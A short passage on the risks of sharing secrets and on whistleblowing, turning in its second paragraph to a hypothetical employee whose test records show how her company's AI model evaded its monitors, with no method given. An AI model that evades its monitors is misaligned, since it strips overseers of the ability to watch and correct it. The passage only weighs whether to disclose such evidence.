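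Sharing a secret with a few trusted people is riskier than it seems, as Ellsberg discovered. If someone gives a document to three people, each with an independent 20 percent chance of passing it on, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will. The person sharing it should therefore hand over only what they could bear to see published, unless the recipient can examine the rest securely.

The decision is hardest when the proof is itself dangerous. An employee's test records might show exactly how her company's model evaded its monitors, which would help others build a system that does the same. She could describe the failure without the method and ask for an independent test, but fewer people would believe her, and the company might release the model anyway. If she published the records, every other developer would have the method, even if she had misjudged her own company.
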